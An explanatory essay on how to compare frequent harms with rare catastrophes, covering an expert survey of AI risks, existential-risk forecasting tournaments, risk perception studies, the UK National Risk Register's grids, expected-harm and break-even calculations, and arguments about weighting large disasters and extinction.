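"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that could let an AI system cause mass harm, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, through misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour. "Competitive dynamics" are races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems.

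Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. These probabilities can't be added together because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

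The sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI. Some experts volunteered, and each rated only their own areas, where their concern may be greatest. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

### What average severity hides

Experts rated dangerous capabilities and false information almost equally severe on average (3.49 and 3.44), but they thought dangerous capabilities were much more likely to cause a catastrophe (21.5% versus 12.8%). The exact size of that gap is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap slightly and partly different groups of experts rated the two risks.

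Average severity scores can conceal large differences between risks. Suppose one risk has a 50% chance of substantial harm and a 50% chance of severe harm, while another has a 25% chance of each level from minor to catastrophic. Both have an average severity of 3.5, but only the second can cause a catastrophe.

The scale adds to the problem because it treats every step between levels as equal. Moving from negligible to minor adds one point, as does moving from severe to catastrophic. In money, the first step is from thousands of dollars to at most a million, while the second is from billions to at least $100 billion. An average of dollars or deaths would give the catastrophic level far more influence. The full spread of points is therefore more useful than the average for comparing common harms with rare disasters.

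The survey also asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that most concerned them. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and unsafe trust in their advice, ranked eighth but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been reacting to prominent risks outside their own field, or to harms that the severity scale misses. Another possibility is that many cared about how common the harm is. A harm that affects a very large number of people a little can reasonably be a top concern without scoring highly on a scale of how bad things could get.

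### What counts as catastrophic in the survey

An outcome could count as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. One way to compare the two thresholds is to use the value that governments place on preventing a death when they assess safety rules. The US Department of Transportation uses roughly $13 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. At that value, $100 billion equals about 7,700 deaths, and one million deaths equal $13 trillion, so the threshold for deaths is about 130 times as high as the threshold for money. It would still be ten times as high at $1 million per death, and the two would match only at $100,000 per death.

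The lower threshold matters more because MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied to any kind of harm. A financial loss of $100 billion would therefore count as catastrophic even if nobody died, although it is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly economic output.

A common harm could also reach that total gradually. Scams that cost $20 billion a year would add up to $100 billion in five years, and the question didn't clearly exclude cumulative totals. In early tests, the catastrophic level began at $10 billion, but the researchers raised it because some existing damage already exceeded that. One expert doubted that anyone could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. That expert was forecasting many ordinary losses, which the survey's results don't separate from a single disaster.

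The 21.5% figure is therefore not the chance of a million deaths. Readers can easily mistake it for that because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, opens with the finding about 18 of 24 risks and defines "catastrophic" only further down. Saeri and colleagues argue that many safety frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This argument is much more convincing for a million deaths than for a $100 billion loss, and the published averages don't show how much of the 10% belongs to each. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the survey identifies risks "worth paying attention to now", not ones that will definitely happen.

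### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher threshold in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast various threats to humanity. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events over shorter periods. They worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar reports these median forecasts for AI:

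| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The survey's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the AI experts' figure for 2030, and over 2,000 times the superforecasters'. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the tournament's threshold was 800 times as high in deaths. At $13 million per life, it was about 100,000 times the survey's $100 billion. One person's risk curve could include both a 20% chance that AI causes $100 billion in losses by 2030 and a 0.35% chance that it kills 800 million people.

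Other differences between the survey and the tournament make it hard to say how much real disagreement is left. The survey reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the tournament reported medians. The tournament also ended three years before the survey, just before the release of ChatGPT.

Whether AI or nuclear weapons seem more likely to cause harm depends on how severe the harm is. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

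Deciding whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters is harder. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may have known one another. Their higher scores are therefore weak evidence that their view of AI is more accurate.

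The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 resolved shorter-term questions from a forecasting tournament. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk somewhat. After the tournament, the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relationship with people's views on long-term risk. The institute later brought sceptical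 and worried forecasters together to study why they disagreed.

### Vivid causes of death

People also misjudge risks in predictable ways. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein et al., 1978) reports experiments on 41 causes of death in the United States. In some experiments, participants chose the more common of two causes. In another, they were told the yearly number of deaths from one cause and then estimated the number for each of the others.

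Participants generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also misjudged dramatic events. They rated tornadoes as deadlier than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people, and thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 15 times as many. The researchers suggested that people judge frequency partly by how easily they can remember or imagine examples. News reports cover tornadoes in detail but rarely mention individual deaths from asthma.

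This could raise or lower estimates of either kind of harm. Among common harms, people may overestimate the number of shocking incidents, such as deaths linked to a chatbot, and underestimate quieter ones, such as unfair loan decisions. A catastrophe that appears in films may seem more likely than it is, and one without a memorable precedent may seem less likely. The rise of infectious diseases in the World Economic Forum's impact ranking after COVID-19 fits this pattern. The general tendency to overestimate rare causes of death would also make catastrophes look more likely relative to common harms. But most of the rare causes in the experiment had killed people, so it is less clear whether the tendency extends to events that have never occurred.

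The experiment also showed that a starting figure can affect people's estimates. Participants who learned that 50,000 people a year died in motor vehicle accidents gave higher estimates for most other causes than those who learned that 1,000 died from electrocution. The tournament's organisers found a more extreme effect when they surveyed the public. College graduates who were asked for a percentage gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so either could be responsible. Experts who have thought about the subject for years may be less affected, but they weren't included in this survey.

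### Dread

Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed studies in which people rated hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they seemed. Researchers then looked for ratings that tended to go together. One group of qualities, which Slovic called "dread risk", included a lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. The more a hazard had these qualities, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it.

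Slovic also compared how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and college students both put nuclear power first, while risk experts put it 20th and motor vehicles first.

Dread could therefore raise people's estimates of the risk from catastrophes that seem uncontrollable, including an AI takeover, and from common harms that feel sinister, such as constant surveillance. People could underrate familiar dangers that they feel able to control, such as driving, because these cause little dread. A catastrophe that develops slowly out of everyday activities might also cause too little dread. However, Slovic's studies don't prove that dread changes estimates of *likelihood*, because they measured how risky hazards seemed overall and found only a correlation between dread and perceived risk.

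In Slovic's research, experts' rankings of risk closely followed the number of deaths per year, while the public gave extra weight to the potential for catastrophe. That potential is part of severity, so some of the difference may reflect the two groups answering different questions rather than a mistake by the public. Slovic argued that the public's idea of risk included legitimate concerns that experts left out.

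## Combining likelihood and severity in grids and expected values

An analyst can combine estimates of a harm's likelihood and severity by plotting them on a grid or by multiplying them. Grids, also called risk matrices, are popular in fields from counterterrorism to road building because they are quick to read and don't require exact figures. But they can give similar ratings to very unequal dangers, especially when one is a rare catastrophe.

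### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government publishes one of the best-documented grids in its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment of the country's most serious risks. The register covers 87 individual risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, and eight linked scenarios. Officials score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The example figures for deaths and costs below come from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

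| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The 2026 edition seems to use the same impact bands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes that edition's "moderate" level as up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches the 2025 figures.

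Both scales are roughly logarithmic, with each band about five times as high as the one below it, so that very unequal risks fit on one page. Deaths and money are only part of the impact score, so a disaster can count as catastrophic without killing many people.

The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because the register covers emergencies, which are all fairly unlikely. A harm like hazard A, which kills people every year, would get the same likelihood score as an emergency with a 30% chance of happening.

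Two risks with the same likelihood score may not be equally likely, because the register uses a shorter time horizon for malicious acts. Suppose a cyber attack has a 20% chance over two years and a flood has a 20% chance over five. Both score 4. If the yearly chance of the attack stays the same, its chance over five years is about 43%, which would score 5.

### One scenario for each risk

Each pair of scores describes only the reasonable worst-case scenario, which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this scenario is one row of the table. A full description of the risk would have many rows, and the choice of row affects both scores.

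The UK's pandemic figures show the effect. According to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, the UK Health Security Agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years at more than 25%. The UK government gives the pandemic scenario in its register a 5–25% chance over the same period. The two figures are compatible if the agency's covers any such pandemic and the government's covers only one that could make half the population ill.

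Leaving out extreme scenarios keeps plans realistic, but it can also leave out most of the expected harm. A hazard with a 4% chance of killing 2,000 people and a 0.1% chance of killing ten million has 10,080 expected deaths. If officials dismiss the larger disaster as too unlikely to plan for and plot only the smaller one, they account for just 80 of those deaths.

The independent UK COVID-19 Inquiry criticised the reliance on single scenarios in its first report, in 2024, and found that the government had focused its planning too narrowly on pandemic influenza. The government had assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases that spread by the same route. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

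In its 2025 register, the UK government responded that it was revising its worst-case scenarios to include "multiple and varied" ones. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, an online entry from the register, lists variations that include a new coronavirus, a new sexually transmitted infection and an enterovirus (a type of virus that is usually mild but can attack the nervous system). These give planners more scenarios to work with, but the 2026 grid still has only one entry for a pandemic. Floods have three entries, for tides, rivers and surface water, so the government could presumably plot a mild and a severe pandemic separately.

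Plotting risks one by one also makes it hard to show disasters that happen together. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee objected in *Are we ready?* (2026) that existing plans mostly deal with one crisis at a time. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, had said in a written answer to Parliament in March, *National Security* (Jarvis, 2026), that policy makers are encouraged to look for linked and compound risks at every update. Such links can greatly raise the chance of a combined disaster. If power, water and phone networks each had a 5% chance of failing independently, the chance of losing all three would be about 1 in 8,000. If a power failure always brought down the other two, it would be at least 1 in 20.

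### Slow harms, which the grid leaves out

The register covers only "acute" risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 slower ones, including climate change, the effects of AI, and antimicrobial resistance (infections that drugs no longer cure). The register last included chronic risks in 2020. The government says estimates of probability and impact work less well for widespread, long-lasting problems, so it explores how these might develop instead.

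This makes some sense, since there is little point in asking how likely something is when it is already happening. But it means that readers cannot use the grid to compare a steady harm with a sudden one. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) estimates that antimicrobial resistance kills 7,600 people a year in the UK. At that rate, it kills 38,000 in five years. Antimicrobial resistance is not on the grid, even though a sudden event that killed as many people would be far above the threshold for a catastrophe.

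Chronic risks can also make emergencies worse. For example, a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against the bacterial infections that often follow a viral one.

### A pandemic and a water failure in the same cell

On the 2026 grid, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply are in the same cell because both have a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%.

The Cabinet Office's pandemic scenario for the 2023 edition involves a respiratory disease that nobody manages to slow down. Half the population falls ill, and of those, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. That comes to about 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. The 2026 edition still assumes that half the population falls ill.

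The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, from the same 2023 edition, describes the failure of one or more treatment works in a single region. Taps run dry, or the water is unsafe even after boiling, and schools, hospitals and prisons struggle to function. Water companies have to provide another supply within 24 hours. The scenario includes no estimate of deaths. A long failure could kill people, but it is hard to see how a regional one could kill close to 840,000.

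The shared cell may be justified, because a water failure can score highly for disrupting essential services. But its impact score rose from the lowest of five bands in the 2025 edition to the highest in 2026. The UK government attributes the change to further analysis, which showed much greater effects on essential services. When one review can move a risk across the entire scale, the scores are less certain than the bands suggest.

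The larger problem is that the top band has no upper limit. An event that kills 1,100 people and one that kills 840,000 both score 5 for deaths. If the government added more bands, each with an upper limit five times the previous one, 840,000 deaths would fall in the ninth. A risk in the same cell as the pandemic and the water failure could therefore have about 50 expected deaths over five years (5% of 1,000) or 210,000 (25% of 840,000).

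### Cox's criticism of grids

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of such grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Many of the other pairs get the same rating even though one hazard is far worse, a problem Cox called "range compression".

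A grid can also wrongly rank a frequent, mild harm below a rarer, more severe one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a U.S. military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small spill counts as negligible in severity and the large one as marginal or critical. The small spill therefore gets a medium rating overall and the large one a high rating, even though 840 one-ounce spills a week add up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much fuel as the large spill.

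It can just as easily underrate a rare catastrophe. Consider two risks on the UK's grid:

| | Risk X | Risk Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over five years | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,100 | 800,000 |
| Likelihood score | 3 | 2 |
| Impact score for deaths | 5 | 5 |
| Expected deaths | About 12 | 7,200 |

X outranks Y in the grid because both death tolls are in the top band and X's probability is just above the 1% boundary. But Y has about 600 times as many expected deaths as X.

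The same thing happens with hazards A and B. Over five years, A is certain to kill 5,000 people, and B has about a 0.5% chance of killing 10 million. On the UK's bands, both would score 5 for deaths, but A would score 5 for likelihood and B only 2. Anyone reading the grid would put A first, although B's expected deaths are ten times as high.

Cox also showed that a grid can do worse than chance when likelihood falls as severity rises. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through the proofs, explains that a grid can rank risks wrongly even when likelihood and severity are unrelated, and that these errors become more common when the two move in opposite directions.

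A simple grid shows how this can happen. It measures likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5. A risk is "low" if it is below 0.5 on both scales, "medium" if it is above 0.5 on one, and "high" if it is above 0.5 on both. Suppose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, so worse harms are less likely.

| Type of harm | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
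| Frequent and mild | 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The harm in the table with the lowest rating has the highest expected harm. This would be true with other numbers too, because under the same assumption the expected harm of a "low" risk is always above 0.125 and that of a "medium" risk is always below it. Using the ratings to decide which of the two is worse would therefore always give the wrong answer, which is less accurate than tossing a coin.

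Catastrophes are usually less likely than everyday harms, which is the pattern that causes this trouble. Its extent depends on where the grid's designers put the boundaries, and the UK's logarithmic bands are a better choice than equal ones. If every band covered exactly a factor of five, a reader could add each risk's two scores and compare the totals. A risk whose total was higher by two or more would have the higher expected harm. If the totals differed by one, the ranking could be wrong, but only by a factor of less than five. These guarantees don't hold for catastrophes because the top band is open-ended, which is why the grid can misrank X and Y by a factor of about 600.

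### The case for using grids anyway

Governments don't need a precise ranking for every use of a grid. The UK government uses its own mainly to plan for emergencies, and many different emergencies may require officials to treat mass casualties, restore essential services or deal with contamination. The register is supposed to cover a representative range of these problems, not every possible disaster. If a pandemic and a loss of running water are in the same cell, that matters little to a planner who wants to know whether hospitals could manage without water.

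Grids can also make arguments more productive, because someone who has to choose a row and a column can't simply call a risk "serious", and a colleague who disagrees has to say whether the likelihood or the impact is wrong. Outside experts review the UK's scores, and the register's entry for each risk shows the uncertainty around it. Most estimates of rare disasters are rough, so broad bands may be more honest than exact figures.

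These are good reasons to start with a grid, but not to use one to decide which of two risks deserves more money. Cox argued that nobody can allocate resources effectively from the categories alone, and noted that there was little rigorous research on whether grids improve decisions. The UK government says its method lets people "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". The scores aren't enough to do that for two risks in the catastrophic row, so a reader would have to go back to the probabilities and death tolls behind them.

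### Expected deaths from influenza

Expected harm has no highest category, so it can distinguish risks that a grid puts in the same cell. Influenza is a good test case because it causes both a common harm and a rare catastrophe.

The World Health Organization estimates that seasonal influenza causes between 290,000 and 650,000 deaths from respiratory illness worldwide each year. The likelihood that it returns in any given year is close to 100%, so its expected deaths per year are about the same as its average deaths.

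An influenza pandemic begins when a strain appears that few people are immune to. There have been four since 1918, most recently in 2009, so in most years pandemic influenza kills nobody. In *Pandemic Risk: How Large Are the Expected Losses?* (2018), the economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers estimated its expected toll at about 720,000 deaths a year. They modelled the probability that a pandemic exceeds each level of severity, in effect a risk curve, and used it to calculate the average number of deaths a year. By this measure, pandemic influenza is 1.1 to 2.5 times as great a risk as seasonal influenza.

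Most of the losses in their model come from rare, severe pandemics, and deaths in the historical record are just as concentrated. The pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 together killed roughly 2.5 million people. A commonly cited figure for 1918 is 50 million, though some estimates are below 20 million and others are much higher. The average death toll depends almost entirely on how an analyst treats the 1918 pandemic.

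| Method | Average pandemic deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Count from 1918, with 50 million deaths in the 1918 pandemic | About 490,000 |
| Count from 1918, with 20 million deaths in the 1918 pandemic | About 210,000 |
| Count from 1920, which leaves out the 1918 pandemic | About 24,000 |

The top figure is within the range for seasonal influenza, and the other two are below it. All three are below 720,000, but they are poor guides to the future. The world has more than four times as many people as in 1918, which would raise the toll of a similar virus, but it also has vaccines and antibiotics, which would lower it. The 720,000 estimate is therefore only weak evidence for ranking pandemic influenza first. It is much stronger evidence that the two risks are of similar size, which few people would guess from a typical year.

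Newer estimates of how often pandemics occur don't settle the matter, because expected deaths depend far more on how often the worst ones occur. GB News reported that the UK Health Security Agency puts the chance of a pandemic at more than 25% in five years, which is equivalent to at least 5.6% a year. The rate since 1918 has been about 4.6% a year, counting COVID-19 as well as the four influenza pandemics. But if most of the extra pandemics implied by these rates were as mild as the one in 2009, they would add little to expected deaths.

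### The break-even probability

People who disagree about a rare catastrophe often argue about its exact probability, which may be impossible to establish. To find out whether it has a higher expected harm than a common hazard, they can instead judge whether its probability is above or below the break-even probability, the likelihood at which the two hazards have the same expected harm.

Hazard A causes 1,000 deaths a year and hazard B would kill 10 million people, so B is worse in expected deaths if its yearly probability is above 1,000 divided by 10 million, or 1 in 10,000. For any similar pair of hazards, the threshold is the yearly harm from the common one divided by the severity of the rare one.

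This can end an argument even when the two sides are far apart, as long as they accept expected harm as the measure, which not everyone does. Suppose two analysts give different yearly probabilities for B:

| First analyst | Second analyst | Ratio of estimates | Higher expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 50 | B, according to both |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 million | 500 | A, according to both |
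| 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1.5 | They disagree |

In the second row, the analysts' estimates differ by a factor of 500, but both lead to the same ranking of the hazards. In the last row, the estimates are almost the same, yet the ranking depends on which is right. Choosing the wrong hazard there would matter little, because the expected harms are so close. At 1 in 12,000, B's expected deaths are 833 a year, compared with A's 1,000.

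Analysts may also disagree about severity. If B could kill from one million to 100 million people, the break-even probability ranges from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 100,000. An analyst who is confident that the probability is above 1 in 1,000 can rank B higher without knowing how many people it would kill, and one who is confident that it is below 1 in 100,000 can rank A higher. Analysts need a better estimate of severity only if they think the probability could lie between those figures.

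Comparing expected deaths doesn't settle whether pandemic or seasonal influenza is worse. A pandemic that kills 50 million people would match seasonal influenza in expected annual deaths if its probability were about 1 in 172 a year, assuming seasonal influenza kills 290,000 people annually, or about 1 in 77 if it kills 650,000. This ignores milder pandemics, which add little. The record since 1918 contains one such 50-million-death pandemic in 108 years, a rate between those two probabilities, and a single event reveals little about the true rate.

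The answer is clearer for antimicrobial resistance and the UK's pandemic scenario. At 7,600 deaths a year, resistance kills 38,000 people in five years, so the break-even probability for the pandemic is 38,000 ÷ 840,000, or about 4.5%. The government's range for the pandemic, 5–25%, is entirely above this. An official who believes 6% and one who believes 20% should therefore agree that the pandemic has more expected deaths. But 840,000 is the death toll if nothing slows the disease. If vaccines and other measures halved it, the break-even probability would rise to about 9%, and the two officials would disagree.

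Someone who is unsure of a probability has to compare the break-even point with the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each is, rather than with the most likely value. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that hazard B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of striking each year, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 500. The average is about 1 in 4,800, which is above break-even, so the analyst should rank B higher despite being 90% sure that its probability is below 1 in 10,000. A colleague who has the same best guess but gives the 1 in 500 figure only a 1% chance gets an average of about 1 in 33,000, and should rank A higher.

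## Deciding how much weight a small chance of disaster deserves

The simplest rule for choosing between hazards is to minimise expected deaths. It gives hazard B, with 10,000 expected deaths a year, priority over hazard A, with 1,000. In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, Broome (2013) defends this kind of reasoning with the example of a fire extinguisher. A house probably won't catch fire, but a fire would be so bad that even a small chance of one can justify buying an extinguisher. Broome admits there are reasons to doubt the theory behind the rule, but thinks it is closer to the truth than the alternatives.

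Some critics think the rule gives rare disasters too little weight, because it treats a million deaths in one event as no worse than a million separate deaths. Others think it gives them too much, because a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else.

### Extra weight for large accidents

Some safety regulators have required large accidents to be disproportionately rare. They draw a limit line on the graph of a plant's risk curve, and the curve should stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general form:

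Yearly probability of N or more deaths ≤ K / Nᵅ

K is the highest permitted probability of an accident that kills anyone, and α sets how steeply the line falls. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if α is 1, and a hundred times rarer if α is 2. The Dutch line for chemical plants and similar sites used an α of 2 and a K of 1 in 1,000.

| Deaths | Highest permitted probability, α = 1 | Highest permitted probability, α = 2 |
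|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

The Netherlands has since replaced its test for large accidents with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic gas, but kept its limit on the risk at any one location, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. It made the change through its new Environment Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024 (Boeve and Groothuijse, *Kroniek van het omgevingsrecht*, 2024).

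The usual argument for the steeper line is that the public reacts more strongly to 1,000 deaths in one explosion than to 1,000 separate deaths on the roads, but that reaction doesn't by itself show that the explosion is worse. A better argument is that large disasters do harm that the death toll leaves out, such as overwhelmed hospitals and ruined local economies. But an analyst who can estimate those losses should add them to the severity of the scenario, and then has no reason to give each death extra weight as well.

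In *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, Beninson and Lindell suggest giving severity more weight at very low probabilities, for example by raising it to a power above 1 before multiplying it by the probability. Their example is an accident from a German reactor study that would expose the population to a total radiation dose of 420 million units. For 25 reactors over one year, the expected dose was 0.2 units. The real dose would be either zero or 420 million, so the average, like hazard B's, could never occur. But this uncertainty doesn't show that severity should get more weight, since someone could equally well respond to it by ignoring the accident.

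If 1,000 people each run an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of dying this year, the expected toll is one death, the same as if a single event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them all. Each person's chance of survival is also the same. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) separates two reasons someone might prefer the independent risks, which people tend to confuse. One is an aversion to large death tolls, and the other is a dislike of having no control over a shared fate. Linnerooth-Buyer finds the second easier to defend, because it doesn't imply that a life is worth more when other people die too. The economist Richard Zeckhauser reasoned that a disaster could even be the lesser evil, since fewer relatives would be left to grieve.

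The main objection to giving large disasters extra weight is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would prevent 50 separate deaths a year. The second would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, saving an average of ten lives a year. If officials square each death toll before multiplying by its probability, the first programme scores 50 and the second scores 100,000. They would choose the second, and an average of 40 more people would die each year than under the first.

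Ralph Keeney showed, in an argument that Linnerooth-Buyer sets out, that aversion to large tolls can also conflict with fairness. If two people each face a 50% chance of death, the expected toll is one death, the same as if 1,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 chance. Most people would rather spread the risk, but spreading it means that as many as 1,000 people could die instead of at most two. Someone who cared only about avoiding large tolls would therefore have to concentrate the risk on the two people.

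Another problem with limit lines, according to Evans and Verlander (1997) in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, is that they are inconsistent. The old Dutch line allowed a 1 in 10 million chance of 100 or more deaths. A plant with a 1.1 in 10 million chance of killing 100 people, and no other risk, would exceed the limit. A second plant could have a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 100 people and a 99 in 10 million chance of killing ten, and still meet the limit at every death toll. Yet the second plant has about ten times the expected deaths of the first, and it is still worse if officials weight accidents by the square of their death tolls. Evans and Verlander recommend minimising the average harm from accidents instead, with each toll weighted by how bad people judge it to be.

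Dutch practice wasn't uniform either. *How safe is safe enough?* contrasts the industrial limits with the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences, which gave every death the same weight, even though a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* rejects any formula that uses only the number of deaths, partly because accidents signal future trouble. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody but led to much stricter regulation of American reactors.

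### Risk-weighted decisions

A person can also be cautious by giving more weight to the worse possible results of a choice, whatever their size. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, sets out a theory of this kind, called risk-weighted expected utility. For a choice with two possible results, the calculation is:

Value = worse result + r(p) × (better result − worse result)

Here p is the probability of the better result, and r is a function that reflects the person's attitude to risk. With r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which makes the chance of the better result count for less.

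Hazard B has a 0.999 chance of killing nobody. Squaring that gives 0.998001, so the value of living with B for a year is −10,000,000 + 0.998001 × 10,000,000, or −19,990. B is now as bad as 19,990 certain deaths, about twice its expected toll, while A stays at 1,000. The break-even probability for B falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20,000. This change is modest compared with squaring the death toll, which would multiply B's score by 10 million. Raising 0.999 to the tenth power instead of squaring it would make B count for about ten times its expected toll.

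Buchak argues that reasonable people can have quite different attitudes to risk, and that no argument will make them all agree. The differences matter most for choices that people make only once, because good and bad luck tend to even out over many repetitions. Two people who accept the same estimates of probability and harm could therefore agree about road safety and disagree about a civilisation-ending event.

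When a policy affects people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, including future people, Buchak thinks governments should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. That supports expensive action on climate change even if the chance of disaster is fairly small. But being cautious on behalf of future people doesn't always favour keeping humanity going. If the worst possible future is a long one full of suffering, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes could make extinction look like the safer choice. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* examines an argument of this kind and resists its conclusion.

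### Extinction and future people

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to say the opposite. The first war does add far more deaths. With today's population, it would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the second would kill only 80 million more. But Parfit reasoned that survivors of the first war could rebuild, and that the Earth should remain habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of human history may still be to come.

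A third hazard makes the disagreement easier to measure. Hazard C has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, and otherwise kills nobody. It causes an expected 8,000 deaths a year, so it ranks between A and B. If future people count as well, its expected harm also depends on how many of them there would have been.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) estimates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. On that estimate, with a 1 in a million chance of happening each year, C has an expected toll of 10 billion lives a year, a million times that of B. By the same arithmetic, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million saves an expected 100 million lives. Bostrom applies this reasoning to every existential catastrophe, which means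 human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. As a rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole, he proposes maximising the chance that no such catastrophe happens.

How much weight a small chance of catastrophe deserves depends on whether it is bad that people who could have existed never do. Broome illustrates this by comparing the likely and unlikely effects of climate change. On World Health Organization figures, the likely warming will kill tens of millions of people. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of killing billions also has expected deaths in the tens of millions, so if only deaths count, it doesn't greatly outweigh the likely harm. It does so only if the people who would never be born also count. Broome conservatively estimates that extinction in the next few thousand years would prevent tens of trillions of lives.

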